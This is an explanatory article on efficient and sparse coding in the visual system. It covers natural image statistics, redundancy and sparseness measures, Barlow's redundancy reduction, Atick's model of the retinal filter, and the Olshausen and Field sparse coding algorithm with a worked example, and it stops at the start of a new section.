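# Sparse coding and efficient coding in visual cortex, and what they show about dictionary learning

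## What are receptive fields, redundancy and sparseness?

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory neurons have adapted to carry information about natural signals well under limits such as noise, energy and cell number. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, trace it to Fred Attneave, who argued in 1954 that perception serves to describe what reaches the eye economically, and to Horace Barlow, who applied the idea to sensory neurons in 1961. Sparse coding is its best-known form in vision. It describes each image as a weighted sum of a few elements from a large dictionary, a set of small image patterns that an algorithm learns from examples. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained such a dictionary on photographs of natural scenes and obtained patterns similar to those that many cells in the visual cortex respond to. Researchers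 have since applied the same kind of decomposition to the activity inside artificial neural networks, hoping to find meaningful features.

### From the retina to the cortex

Photoreceptors in the retina respond to light. After some processing within the retina, its output neurons, the ganglion cells, send electrical impulses (spikes) along the optic nerve to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus. LGN cells project to the primary visual cortex, or V1. Modelers often treat the LGN as a simple relay, as in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst, 2012). V1 has about 40 cells for every cell in the visual thalamus, according to the lecture notes *Sparse Coding* (Braun, 2020), so if V1 economizes on anything, it is the activity of its cells rather than their number.

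The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light can change the neuron's firing (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*). Later authors also use the term for the map of which points in that region excite the cell and which inhibit it. In the retina and the LGN, this map is concentric. Light in the center of an "on"-center cell's field raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it, while an "off"-center cell responds in the opposite way. Because these fields are round, a bar of light moved across one produces about the same response at any orientation.

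Hubel and Wiesel recorded from 303 cells in the visual cortex of anesthetized cats while they projected spots, slits and edges of light on a screen. None of the cells had a concentric receptive field, and 233 were classed as simple cells. A simple cell has excitatory and inhibitory regions that lie side by side, with straight parallel boundaries. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposed regions, so light spread over the whole field has little or no effect. One can therefore use a map of the regions to predict, at least roughly, the response to a new shape. For cells with a long narrow center, turning the stimulus more than 5 to 10 degrees from the best orientation usually abolished the response or greatly reduced it.

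The other 70 were complex cells. These too respond to a slit, edge or bar at a particular orientation, but over a range of positions, and a map made with small spots does not predict their responses. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere across about 16 degrees of the visual field, as long as the bright side was on the left. The split between 233 simple and 70 complex cells is uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that some of those might have shown complex properties on further study. In the textbook account, which LibreTexts' *The Thalamus and Primary Visual Cortex* follows, LGN cells combine to drive simple cells, and simple cells combine to drive complex cells.

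Simple cells attracted theorists because they come close to being linear filters. A linear filter assigns a weight to each point of the image, multiplies the brightness there by the weight, and adds up the products. The usual idealization of a simple cell's weights is the Gabor function, a sine wave under a Gaussian window:

g(x, y) = exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

The exponential confines the filter to a small patch, whose width and length depend on the two σ's. The cosine produces stripes across the patch. Their spatial frequency f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and the phase φ determines whether a bright bar, a dark bar or an edge sits in the middle. In this formula the stripes are vertical, and rotating the axes gives the other orientations. A Gabor-like filter is any filter that is localized, oriented, and tuned to a band of spatial frequencies.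 Simoncelli and Olshausen report bandwidths of 0.5 to 1.5 octaves for cortical simple cells, where an octave is a doubling of frequency.

### What natural images have in common

Photographs of forests and streets are a tiny, special subset of all the images a camera's pixels could form. Two regularities in these images matter most here.

One regularity concerns spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of gratings, each with its own frequency, orientation, amplitude and phase, and the power at a given frequency is the squared amplitude of the gratings there. In natural images, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f and power as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. Most of the power is in slow changes of brightness across the scene, and little is in fine detail. The pixels show the same regularity, since neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness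 and the correlation weakens with distance. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, one can compute the power spectrum from the pairwise correlations and vice versa.

The reason the exponent is near 2 is less settled. One common explanation is that the world is scale-invariant, meaning that the statistics stay the same when the observer moves nearer or farther away. Only a power law keeps its shape under such a change. Other researchers attribute the exponent to edges, because a single edge has a 1/f² spectrum. Simoncelli and Olshausen also cite work by Ruderman and by Lee and Mumford, who argue that the falloff comes from the particular distribution of objects' sizes and distances.

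The power spectrum records how strong each grating is but not its phase, which determines where the stripes fall. An edge arises where gratings of many frequencies all pass from dark to light at the same place. Shifting each grating by a random amount destroys the edge but leaves the power spectrum, and therefore every pairwise correlation, unchanged.

Simoncelli and Olshausen show this with two images. They first generate Gaussian noise and give it the 1/f amplitudes of natural images. The result has the same pixel correlations as natural images but looks like clouds, with no edges or contours. Then they whiten a natural photograph, rescaling its gratings until all frequencies have equal power and the pixels no longer correlate. Its lines, edges and contours are still plainly visible. A method that uses only the average products of pairs of pixels therefore cannot find them.

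The other regularity appears in the responses of Gabor-like filters to natural images. David Field in 1987 and John Daugman in 1989 noted that the histogram of these responses has a sharp peak at zero and much longer tails than a Gaussian of the same variance. Most patches of most scenes (sky, wall, road) produce almost no response in a given filter, but occasionally a well-placed edge produces a strong one. A common measure of how heavy-tailed a distribution is is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for these responses.

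Heavy-tailed filter responses also show that natural images are not Gaussian. A filter response is a weighted sum of pixels, and any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian. If the pixels were jointly Gaussian, every filter's responses would have a Gaussian histogram, but those of Gabor-like filters do not. Means and pairwise correlations fully describe a Gaussian source, but they miss some of the structure in natural images, including edges.

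### Entropy, mutual information and redundancy

Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 supplies the units for all this. Entropy measures how uncertain one is, on average, about a variable X before seeing it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all values. The unit is the bit. Four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits; if one of the four becomes more likely than the rest the entropy drops, and if it becomes certain the entropy is zero.

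Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains in X, on average, once Y is known:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

In neuroscience, X is typically the stimulus and Y is the response of a neuron or population. If knowing the response does not reduce uncertainty about the stimulus, the mutual information is zero.

Redundancy is the fraction of a channel's capacity that goes unused because some messages are more likely than others or because parts of the message predict other parts:

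R = 1 − H/H_max

Here H is the entropy of the actual signals and H_max is the largest entropy possible with the same set of symbols. For example, two pixels that are each black half the time and white half the time have a joint entropy of 2 bits if they vary independently, which is the maximum. If they always match, their joint entropy is only 1 bit, so their mutual information is 1 bit and the redundancy is one half.

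Natural images are closer to the second case than one might guess. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels with 8 bits of gray level could carry 512 bits, but Graham and Field cite estimates that natural patches of this size have about 40 percent of that entropy, which puts their redundancy near 0.6. The share is still lower for larger patches. In 1987, Daniel Kersten asked people to guess missing pixels in 4-bit pictures. From the share of correct guesses, he estimated that a pixel holds about 1.4 bits of new information, which makes the redundancy about 0.65. Both figures are rough, but their agreement lends them some support because the methods have little in common.

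Redundancy is a property of the signals, and a code's efficiency depends on which signals it encodes. Simoncelli and Olshausen stress that a set of neurons whose code is optimal for one collection of inputs may not be optimal for another. Barlow's hypothesis that early sensory neurons remove redundancy from their input is therefore a claim about a particular environment.

### Measuring sparseness

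Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, place sparse codes between two extremes, local and dense codes. In a local code, each stimulus has its own neuron, which makes the code easy to read out but limits N neurons to N stimuli. In a dense code, about half of the neurons are active at any time, which allows up to 2ᴺ patterns but makes them hard to decode and superimpose. A sparse code activates a small subset of the neurons. With 5 of 100 neurons active, there are about 75 million possible patterns, and two random patterns usually share no active neurons.

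Real neurons do not switch neatly between on and off, so a measure of sparseness has to work with graded firing rates. Kurtosis is one candidate, but Foldiak and Endres doubt that it suits rates, which cannot go below zero. Physiologists mostly use a measure that Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced and that William Vinje and Jack Gallant later rescaled:

S = (1 − mean(r)² / mean(r²)) / (1 − 1/N)

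The r's are N firing rates, and S ranges from 0, when all the rates are equal, to 1, when only one is nonzero. According to *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, the Treves-Rolls measure came from formal work on the capacity of neural networks and requires no assumption about the shape of the rate distribution. For reference, an exponential distribution of rates gives S = 0.5 when N is large.

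An example with four neurons with a mean rate of 2 spikes per second shows how it behaves. The last column gives the result after adding a baseline of 2 spikes per second to every rate.

| Rates | mean(r)² | mean(r²) | S | S with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.57 |
| (4, 2, 1, 1) | 4 | 5.5 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Mean(r²) equals mean(r)² plus the variance of the rates, so the numerator of S is the variance divided by mean(r²). The baseline lowers S because adding a constant to every rate raises mean(r²) without changing the variance. Multiplying all rates by the same factor leaves S unchanged. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, regard the sensitivity to a baseline as appropriate, since the arguments for sparse codes involve energy and spikes use energy whether or not a stimulus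 caused them. But subtracting spontaneous firing can change a result. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), who recorded from inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area, found that population responses had the heaviest tails when spontaneous firing was subtracted.

The r's in the formula can be one neuron's responses to many stimuli or many neurons' responses to one stimulus. The first gives lifetime sparseness, which is high when the neuron responds to few of the stimuli. The second gives population sparseness, which is high when few of the neurons respond. The two measures are not interchangeable, though it is tempting to substitute one for the other, particularly when an electrode records only one cell at a time.

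Lifetime sparseness can be high when population sparseness is low, and vice versa. Suppose four neurons all fire at 8 spikes per second to the same one of four pictures and stay silent for the rest. Each neuron has the rates (8, 0, 0, 0) across pictures, which gives a lifetime sparseness of 1. But the picture that excites them produces the rates (8, 8, 8, 8) across neurons, which gives a population sparseness of 0. (For the other three pictures, S is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.) Now suppose instead that one neuron fires at 8 spikes per second to every picture and the other three fire at 1. Population sparseness is then 0.73 for every picture, but each neuron has a lifetime sparseness of 0 because it responds identically to all four pictures.

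The first discrepancy arises when neurons respond together, and the second arises when their overall rates differ. Berkes and colleagues correct for the second by dividing each recorded neuron's rates by their root-mean-square value over time before computing population sparseness. No similar correction exists for the first. The two averages agree if the neurons are statistically independent, but V1 neurons are not. Willmore and colleagues call the correlation between the two measures surprisingly poor for some coding schemes.

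Activity sparseness, a cruder version of population sparseness, is the fraction of neurons whose response to a stimulus stays at or below a threshold. For the rates (4, 2, 1, 1), it is 0.75 with a threshold of 3 and 0.5 with a threshold of 1.5, so the value is hard to interpret without the threshold. Berkes and colleagues set the threshold at the 68th percentile of the recorded firing rates, so if all the rates shift or scale together, the threshold does too. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* uses a fixed threshold of four spikes, so a higher baseline can make more neurons count as active.

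Published values also need to be compared with care, because definitions differ. Some authors report the ratio mean(r)²/mean(r²), for which lower values mean greater sparseness. *Population imaging at subcellular resolution supports specific and local inhibition*, a study of the olfactory bulb, uses "lifetime sparseness" for a quantity that approaches 1 when a cell responds about equally to all odors. Others, including Willmore and colleagues, leave out the division by 1 − 1/N. With their 256 model neurons, this changes population sparseness by less than half a percent, but with four neurons it would lower the maximum from 1 to 0.75. Waydo, in a thesis on sparse codes, adds that estimates are significantly biased when the system is very sparse. A cell that responds to one picture in a thousand will most likely appear silent in an experiment with a hundred.

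## What is redundancy reduction, and does the retina do it?

Attneave, a psychologist, and Barlow, a physiologist, both based their ideas on the redundancy of natural scenes, but they meant slightly different things by an economical description.

*Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (Attneave, 1954) begins with a guessing game. Attneave divided a simple picture (a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk, against a white wall) into 4,000 cells and had people guess the color of each cell, row by row, until they got it right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people each made between 13 and 26. From their errors he estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which makes it 97.5 to 99.5 percent redundant, though a picture with three flat colors is an easy case.

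People made most of their errors at edges, especially at corners. They stopped making errors at a straight edge once they had crossed it a few times, and they could use symmetry to predict the right side of the bottle from the left. Attneave concluded that information is concentrated along contours, especially where they change direction most sharply. In another experiment, 80 people marked the ten points that best represented each of 16 outlines, and they mostly picked the sharp bends.

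Attneave was willing to lose information to make a description shorter. He constructed a field of 19,600 cells, each black or white at random. The field has no redundancy, yet it looks like a uniform texture, and he argued that an observer would not mind if one replaced it with any other random field of the same grain.

### Barlow's sensory relays

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what sensory relays are for. A relay is any stage from the retina to the cortex where one set of neurons passes messages to another. He considered three answers, which he thought were compatible. Relays might detect "passwords", particular stimuli that call for a particular response, such as the small moving object that makes a frog snap. They might be filters that other parts of the brain adjust. Or they might recode messages to reduce redundancy while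 losing little information. The first two operations discard most of the input, whereas the third is in principle reversible, so the input could be recovered exactly.

To make the third idea precise, Barlow assumed noiseless fibers that either fire or stay silent in each short time slot. With F fibers, n slots per second and a fraction p of slots containing an impulse, the capacity of the pathway is

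C = −F·n·[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

Capacity is greatest when p, the probability of an impulse in a time slot, is ½, and Barlow assumed that real fibers fire less often than that. If the number of fibers and the slot length are fixed, carrying the same information in a smaller capacity requires lowering p. Reducing redundancy then means using fewer impulses on average, by giving common messages outputs with few impulses and leaving the outputs with many impulses for rare messages.

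The smallest case has two input fibers, A and B, and two output fibers, X and Y. It comes from a "code finder" that Barlow (1959), in *Sensory mechanisms, the reduction of redundancy, and intelligence*, had presented as joint work with P. E. K. Donaldson. There are 24 reversible ways to match the four input patterns to the four output patterns. Suppose that both inputs are fairly rare and that B seldom fires without A, with these illustrative probabilities:

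| Input | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.80 | neither |
| A alone | 0.10 | X alone |
| A and B | 0.09 | Y alone |
| B alone | 0.01 | X and Y |

The average number of impulses per time slot drops from 0.29 to 0.21. The mutual information between the two fibers drops from 0.20 bits to less than 0.001, so the outputs are almost independent. The code with the fewest impulses does not always make the outputs this independent. Fiber X now fires exactly when A and B differ, which no one could discover by studying its response to either input alone. Barlow predicted from this that neurons' outputs may correspond to rather complex features of the input. He also predicted that neurons would respond more weakly to usual stimuli, and that the recoding would change when the probabilities of the stimuli change.

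He expected recoding to help animals learn as well as save impulses. An animal that learns from rewards and punishments has to find out which of an enormous number of sensory patterns goes with them. After recoding, the number of impulses in a message roughly indicates how rare the message is, so the animal can confine its search to patterns about as frequent as the reward or punishment. A rat that runs a maze once a day should look for the cue to the correct turn among things that also happen about once a day. Recoding would make some tasks harder. Controlling the pupil, for example, requires the average light level, which such a code tends to subtract.

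### Few active neurons and independent ones

In 1961 Barlow called it amusing to speculate that a single active neuron, out of a very large number, might represent everything an animal perceives at one instant. In 1972 he proposed a more moderate version in *Single Units and Sensation*, in which the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. He called the few active neurons "cardinal cells". Each would be less selective than a hypothetical neuron that represents an entire scene, but more selective than a neuron in a typical distributed code. The quantity to minimize had become the number of active neurons, which is close to the later sparse coding objective.

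Barlow's 1989 paper *Unsupervised Learning* put more weight on independence, under the name of minimum-entropy coding. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, explains the name by splitting redundancy into two parts:

R = [(C − ΣHᵢ) + (ΣHᵢ − H)] / C

C is the capacity, H is the entropy of the whole message, and Hᵢ is the entropy of its i-th element taken alone. The first bracket is positive when some values of an element are more common than others, and the second is positive when elements depend on one another. In written English, unequal letter frequencies account for about 15 percent redundancy, and dependence between letters accounts for about 55 percent.

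A minimum-entropy code keeps H fixed and makes the sum of the Hᵢ as small as possible. At the minimum, if a code can reach it, the second bracket is zero and the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its elements, so the code is also called factorial. For a given capacity, total redundancy stays the same because the dependence becomes unequal use. Such a code is useful for learning because, to notice that two events now occur together more often than chance, an animal needs to know how often they would occur together by chance. If 20 on-off elements are independent, the animal can work this out for any combination from 20 stored probabilities. Otherwise, it has to keep track of about a million combinations.

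### Decorrelating two cells

Suppose that two neighboring cells have Gaussian responses c₁ and c₂, each with variance 1, and a correlation ρ of 0.9. Their mutual information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) = −½ log₂(0.19) ≈ 1.2 bits

We can replace the two responses with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum has variance 1 + ρ = 1.9, the difference has variance 1 − ρ = 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so the new signals no longer share the 1.2 bits. No information about the responses is lost, because taking the sum and difference again, with the same scaling, restores c₁ and c₂. Dividing each new signal by its standard deviation gives both variance 1, which makes the pair white.

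Noise makes whitening less attractive. If each cell has independent noise with variance 0.05, the signal-to-noise ratio is 38 in the sum but only 2 in the difference. Whitening multiplies the noise power in the difference channel by ten. That channel then uses as much of the output range as the much cleaner sum channel, even though its noise power is half its signal power.

### Tests in the fly's eye

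A single neuron has no partner to be redundant with, but it can still waste capacity by using some response levels more than others. To use them all equally often, the response o to a contrast c should follow the cumulative distribution of contrasts:

o(c) = o_max ∫₋₁ᶜ P(c′) dc′

The integral starts at −1 because that is the lowest possible contrast, complete darkness against the background. The curve is steeper where contrasts are more common. Engineers call this kind of mapping histogram equalization.

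Simon Laughlin tested it in 1981. He measured the contrasts along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, and computed the curve from those alone. Then he recorded from large monopolar cells, interneurons in the blowfly's compound eye, while the light suddenly became brighter or dimmer than a steady background. Atick judges the agreement between the curve and the recorded responses "clearly very good". The result is impressive because Laughlin didn't fit the curve to the recordings. But it concerns a single response curve in bright light, where one can neglect noise, and it leaves open what a whole layer of neurons should do.

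In 1982, Mandyam Srinivasan, Laughlin and Andreas Dubs addressed the dependence between neighbors with what they called predictive coding. In their account, the inhibitory surround of a receptive field computes a weighted average of nearby receptors to predict the signal in the center, and the cell transmits the error. For the two cells above, the best prediction of c₁ is 0.9·c₂, and the error has a variance of 0.19. The error therefore needs less than half the range of the original signal, and the saving is the same 1.2 bits. When light is dim and receptors are noisy, the surround should average over more receptors and so become weaker and more diffuse.

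### Deriving the retina's filter

Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich worked out the same kind of argument for the mammalian retina between 1990 and 1992. They modeled every ganglion cell as the same linear filter, shifted to a different place. Let S(f) = A/f² be the power of natural images at spatial frequency f, and K(f) the gain of the filter. The output power is then K²S.

For Gaussian inputs, a linear minimum-entropy code is one that uses the least output power for a given amount of preserved information. In Atick's formulation, it minimizes

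∫ K²S df − λ ∫ log K² df

where the second term penalizes the loss of information and λ sets its weight. Setting the derivative with respect to K² to zero at each frequency gives S − λ/K² = 0, or K² = λ/S. Since S falls as 1/f², the gain K must rise in proportion to f. The output power is then λ at every frequency, so the outputs are white.

Atick compared this with filters that other researchers had measured in bright light. When he multiplied the measured gain by 1/f, the amplitude spectrum of natural images, the result was flat from low frequencies up to the frequency where the gain peaks. The measured gain falls beyond that peak, which pure whitening cannot explain.

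The reason Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, give is noise in the input. Light arrives as photons, and their random arrival adds noise of about equal power N² at all frequencies. Image power keeps falling as frequency rises, so beyond some frequency there is more noise than signal, and a gain proportional to f would amplify it most exactly there. Atick's simplified version of the theory therefore smooths the image first, with a low-pass filter M(f) that also includes the blur of the eye's optics, and then whitens whatever comes through. With N₀² for the noise that synapses add later, the whole filter is

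K_total(f) = √λ · M / √(M²(S + N²) + N₀²)

At low frequencies, the image term M²S dominates the denominator, M cancels, and the gain rises with f as before. At high frequencies, N₀² dominates and the gain falls with M. The filter therefore passes middle frequencies best. In space, it has an excitatory center and an inhibitory surround, or the reverse.

Changing the light level also tests the theory. When the light dims, image power falls with the square of the intensity, but photon noise falls only in proportion to it. The frequency at which noise overtakes signal therefore falls with the square root of intensity, so light 100 times dimmer lowers it to a tenth of its value. The band-pass filter should become low-pass, and the surround should fade. Physiologists had seen this change in cats and monkeys. Atick also compared the predicted curves with measurements of human contrast sensitivity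 at many light levels and found reasonable agreement. He calls the prediction parameter-free, which slightly overstates it because he had to set constants for the optics, the noise and the overall scale, though he used the same ones at every light level.

Decorrelation alone does not explain the center and surround. Any rotation of a set of white signals is also white, so many very different filters would decorrelate the image equally well. Atick gets round receptive fields because he requires the filters to be local and identical from place to place. His model assumes Gaussian images, so it cannot account for edges, which pairwise correlations do not capture.

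### Are the outputs white?

If the early visual system whitens its input, neurons' responses to natural scenes should have flat power spectra. Dan, Atick and Reid (1996), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, tested this prediction for changes over time. They showed movies to cats and recorded from single cells in the LGN. The light in natural movies changes mostly slowly, so its power is concentrated at low temporal frequencies, but the power spectra of the cells' responses were nearly flat. This is good evidence that each cell removes much of the predictability over time in its own input. It doesn't show whether neighboring cells carry the same information, which was the main concern of the spatial theory.

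Recordings from many cells at once fit redundancy reduction less well. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) reports on 152 ganglion cells in salamander retina during natural movies. Their firing rates were less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained. Their power spectrum fell less steeply than that of the scenes but was not flat. The cells also seemed to transmit only the top principal components of the stimulus, the patterns along which it varies most. Jason Puchalla and colleagues had estimated in 2005 that the salamander's ganglion cells represent visual information about ten times over.

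So the retina reduces correlations but is far from removing all redundancy. Whether this counts against efficient coding depends on the noise. If a cell's output is unreliable, a neighbor that carries some of the same information helps to recover it. Dropping the weakest components is also what we would expect from the noise-corrected filter, because noise swamps them.

Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli made this reply quantitative in 2011. They optimized a population of model neurons to carry as much information as possible about natural images, with noise at the input and output and a penalty for every spike. The optimal filters were round, and those with on-centers and those with off-centers formed separate mosaics, each covering the image. When they removed the noise, the optimal filters became oriented, like those of V1 simple cells. In 2021, Na Young Jun, Greg Field and John Pearson found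 in a similar model that noise also determines how the two mosaics should line up. At low noise, on-centers and off-centers should coincide, and at higher noise each should sit in the gaps of the other mosaic. Suva Roy and colleagues found this offset arrangement in the retinas of rodents and primates.

These models reconcile the theory with leftover correlation, but they also make it harder to test. Because the optimum depends on noise levels and energy use, leftover correlation can refute the theory only if someone has measured both independently. The arrangement of the mosaics is a better test than the amount of correlation, because nobody designed the models to produce that arrangement.

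### What Barlow took back

Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, concluded that he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to stress compression and economy in the number of neurons. Part of his reason was that the visual cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibers. If the cortex therefore has more capacity, redundancy must increase, because the cortex cannot add to the information the optic nerve delivers. He had once hoped that very low firing rates in the cortex would offset the extra neurons, but estimates of those rates rose when physiologists began to record from unanesthetized animals.

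He was cautious about the retina as well. It has many more photoreceptors than the optic nerve has fibers, but this ratio probably overstates the bottleneck, because photoreceptors are slow and only a small proportion of them are within their working range in moderate or bright light. He also doubted that lateral inhibition rejects redundant information, because in many cases the low spatial frequencies that it removes from one set of fibers travel in others.

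Barlow also argued that compressed codes make it harder to count events, and so hinder the learning he had originally hoped they would help. In a compressed code, many neurons are active at once and each responds to many different events, so an animal has to estimate how often one event occurs from neurons that also fire for others. One can correct the average error this causes, but not the extra variability, so learning becomes slow or unreliable. In the simpler of two models that Barlow analyzed with Tony Gardner-Medwin, counting 1,000 different inputs efficiently takes about 1,000 neurons, although ten on-off neurons would be enough to tell the inputs apart.

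Redundancy still matters on this view, because regularities in the input are most of what an animal can learn about its surroundings from its own experience. Barlow now wanted a code to make them explicit. If neurons fire rarely and independently, the regularities show up in how often each one fires, and multiplying those frequencies gives the expected frequency of any combination. He therefore still favored a code that uses few impulses, but for a different reason, and he noted that it would also save energy. He thought such a code would be exceedingly difficult to achieve with the number of elements in a real sensory system, and would require a hierarchy of stages.

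## How are features learned from natural images?

Barlow described the properties of a good code but not a way to find one for images. In the mid-1990s, several researchers wrote algorithms to search for such codes in photographs. The algorithms take thousands of small image patches and adjust a set of patterns until the patterns describe the patches well by some criterion. The resulting patterns depend heavily on the criterion.

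### Why principal components are not localized

The standard method at the time was principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the patches vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on until there are as many directions as pixels. Each direction is a small image, and the coefficients of any two directions are uncorrelated. For the pair of correlated cells in the previous section, the principal components are the sum and the difference.

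PCA uses only variances and pairwise correlations. In natural images, the correlation between two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are and hardly at all on where in the patch they lie, so the principal components are approximately sine waves. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) explains that PCA therefore gives gratings that fill the whole patch, in order of their power. A single edge contains many frequencies, so describing it takes many of these components.

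Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, computed all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes. The first few are oriented because they combine only a few low frequencies. Noise with the amplitude spectrum of natural images but random phases has no edges, yet it produced identical-looking components, so their orientation is not evidence that they capture edges.

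As with the retina's filter, decorrelation leaves the choice of rotation open, and PCA is only one choice. Bell and Sejnowski also computed the solution whose filter matrix is symmetric, which they call ZCA. This matrix is C^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix of the pixels. Its filters have a center one pixel wide and an opposing surround, and are identical except for their position. They look more like the retina's filters than like those of simple cells. To find oriented, localized filters, an algorithm therefore needs either extra constraints or statistics beyond pairwise correlations.

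### The image model and its cost

Olshausen and Field started from a linear model of an image patch:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The φᵢ are the dictionary elements (they call them basis functions), which are the same for all images. The coefficients aᵢ change from one image to the next. The elements need not be at right angles to each other, and there may be more of them than the image has dimensions. To choose both elements and coefficients, the algorithm minimizes a cost:

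E = ½ Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, summed over pixels. (The paper leaves out the ½, which only changes the scale of λ.) The second term penalizes activity. The constant λ sets its weight, and σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results.

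All three functions give lower penalties to codes that concentrate their activity in a few coefficients. For example, the coefficients (1, 1) and (√2, 0) have the same sum of squares, but their penalties are 2 and about 1.41 with S = |x|, and about 1.39 and 1.10 with S = log(1 + x²). A penalty on the squares themselves would be the same for both and would not make the code sparse.

Minimizing E takes two nested steps. For each image, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients, which is sparse inference. One way to do this is to let every coefficient follow the downhill slope of E until it settles:

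daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ is the match between element i and the image, computed by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding the products. Cᵢⱼ is the match between elements i and j, computed the same way. An element's match with the image raises its coefficient, overlapping active elements lower it, and the penalty pulls it toward zero. In their simulations, Olshausen and Field used a faster numerical method and stopped when E changed by less than 1 percent.

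The dictionary changes more slowly, after many images. Each element moves according to

Δφᵢ(x, y) = η ⟨aᵢ [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩

where Î is the reconstruction, η is a small learning rate and the angle brackets denote an average over images. The difference I − Î is the residual, the part of the image that the code failed to reproduce. Each element takes up some of the residual in proportion to its coefficient, so an element that was inactive for an image learns nothing from it. The penalty causes much of the residual in the first place by shrinking weak coefficients, and the dictionary then adapts until it can describe images with few active elements and little error.

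Without a constraint on their lengths, the elements would keep growing during training, because doubling an element's length and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the sparsity penalty. Olshausen and Field therefore adjusted the lengths during training to keep the variance of every coefficient equal.

### One code worked out by hand

A two-pixel patch can show how inference works. Suppose the dictionary has three elements, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and the image is (1, 1). The cost is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. All three elements have positive inner products with the image, b = 1, 1 and 1.414. The table gives the cost of three possible codes.

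| Code | Reconstruction | Error term | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1.414) | (2, 2) | 1.000 | 0.341 | 1.341 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.190 |
| (0, 0, 1.314) | (0.929, 0.929) | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.136 |

The first row uses the matches directly as coefficients, as a set of linear filters would, and so describes the image twice. The second row is the best code using only the first two elements, and the last row is the best code overall.

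In the second row, the residual is (0.1, 0.1), and its match with the third element is 0.141. Increasing the third coefficient slightly therefore reduces the error term by 0.141 per unit and raises the penalty by only 0.1 per unit. As the third coefficient grows, less of the image remains for the first two elements to represent, and their coefficients fall to zero. At the best code, the residual is (0.071, 0.071), and its match with each of the first two elements is only 0.071. Increasing either of their coefficients from zero would therefore raise the penalty more than it would reduce the error term.

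The first element matches the image as well as before, but its coefficient drops from 0.9 to 0 because the third element already accounts for the same light. This effect is called explaining away. As a result, the code for a sum of two images is not generally the sum of their codes. The image (1, 0) gives the code (0.9, 0, 0) and the image (0, 1) gives (0, 0.9, 0), but their sum, (1, 1), gives (0, 0, 1.314). Lighting the second pixel reduces the first element's coefficient to 0, even though that element has no weight on the second pixel.

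In the same example, the best code for the slightly uneven image (1, 0.95) still uses only the third element, with a coefficient of 1.279, and leaves a residual of (0.096, 0.046). The learning rule then adds about twice as much to the element's first pixel as to its second, which tilts the element toward the image. The other two elements don't change because their coefficients are zero.

When a dictionary is overcomplete, its elements are not linearly independent, so an image has many possible descriptions. The sparsity penalty activates only the elements needed to describe the image, so the coefficients are not a purely linear function of the image. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) proposed that this could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had found in simple cells. They also proposed that units should affect one another's responses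 to naturalistic images in predictable ways, which a simple linear-filter model of these cells gives no reason to expect.

### The penalty as a prior

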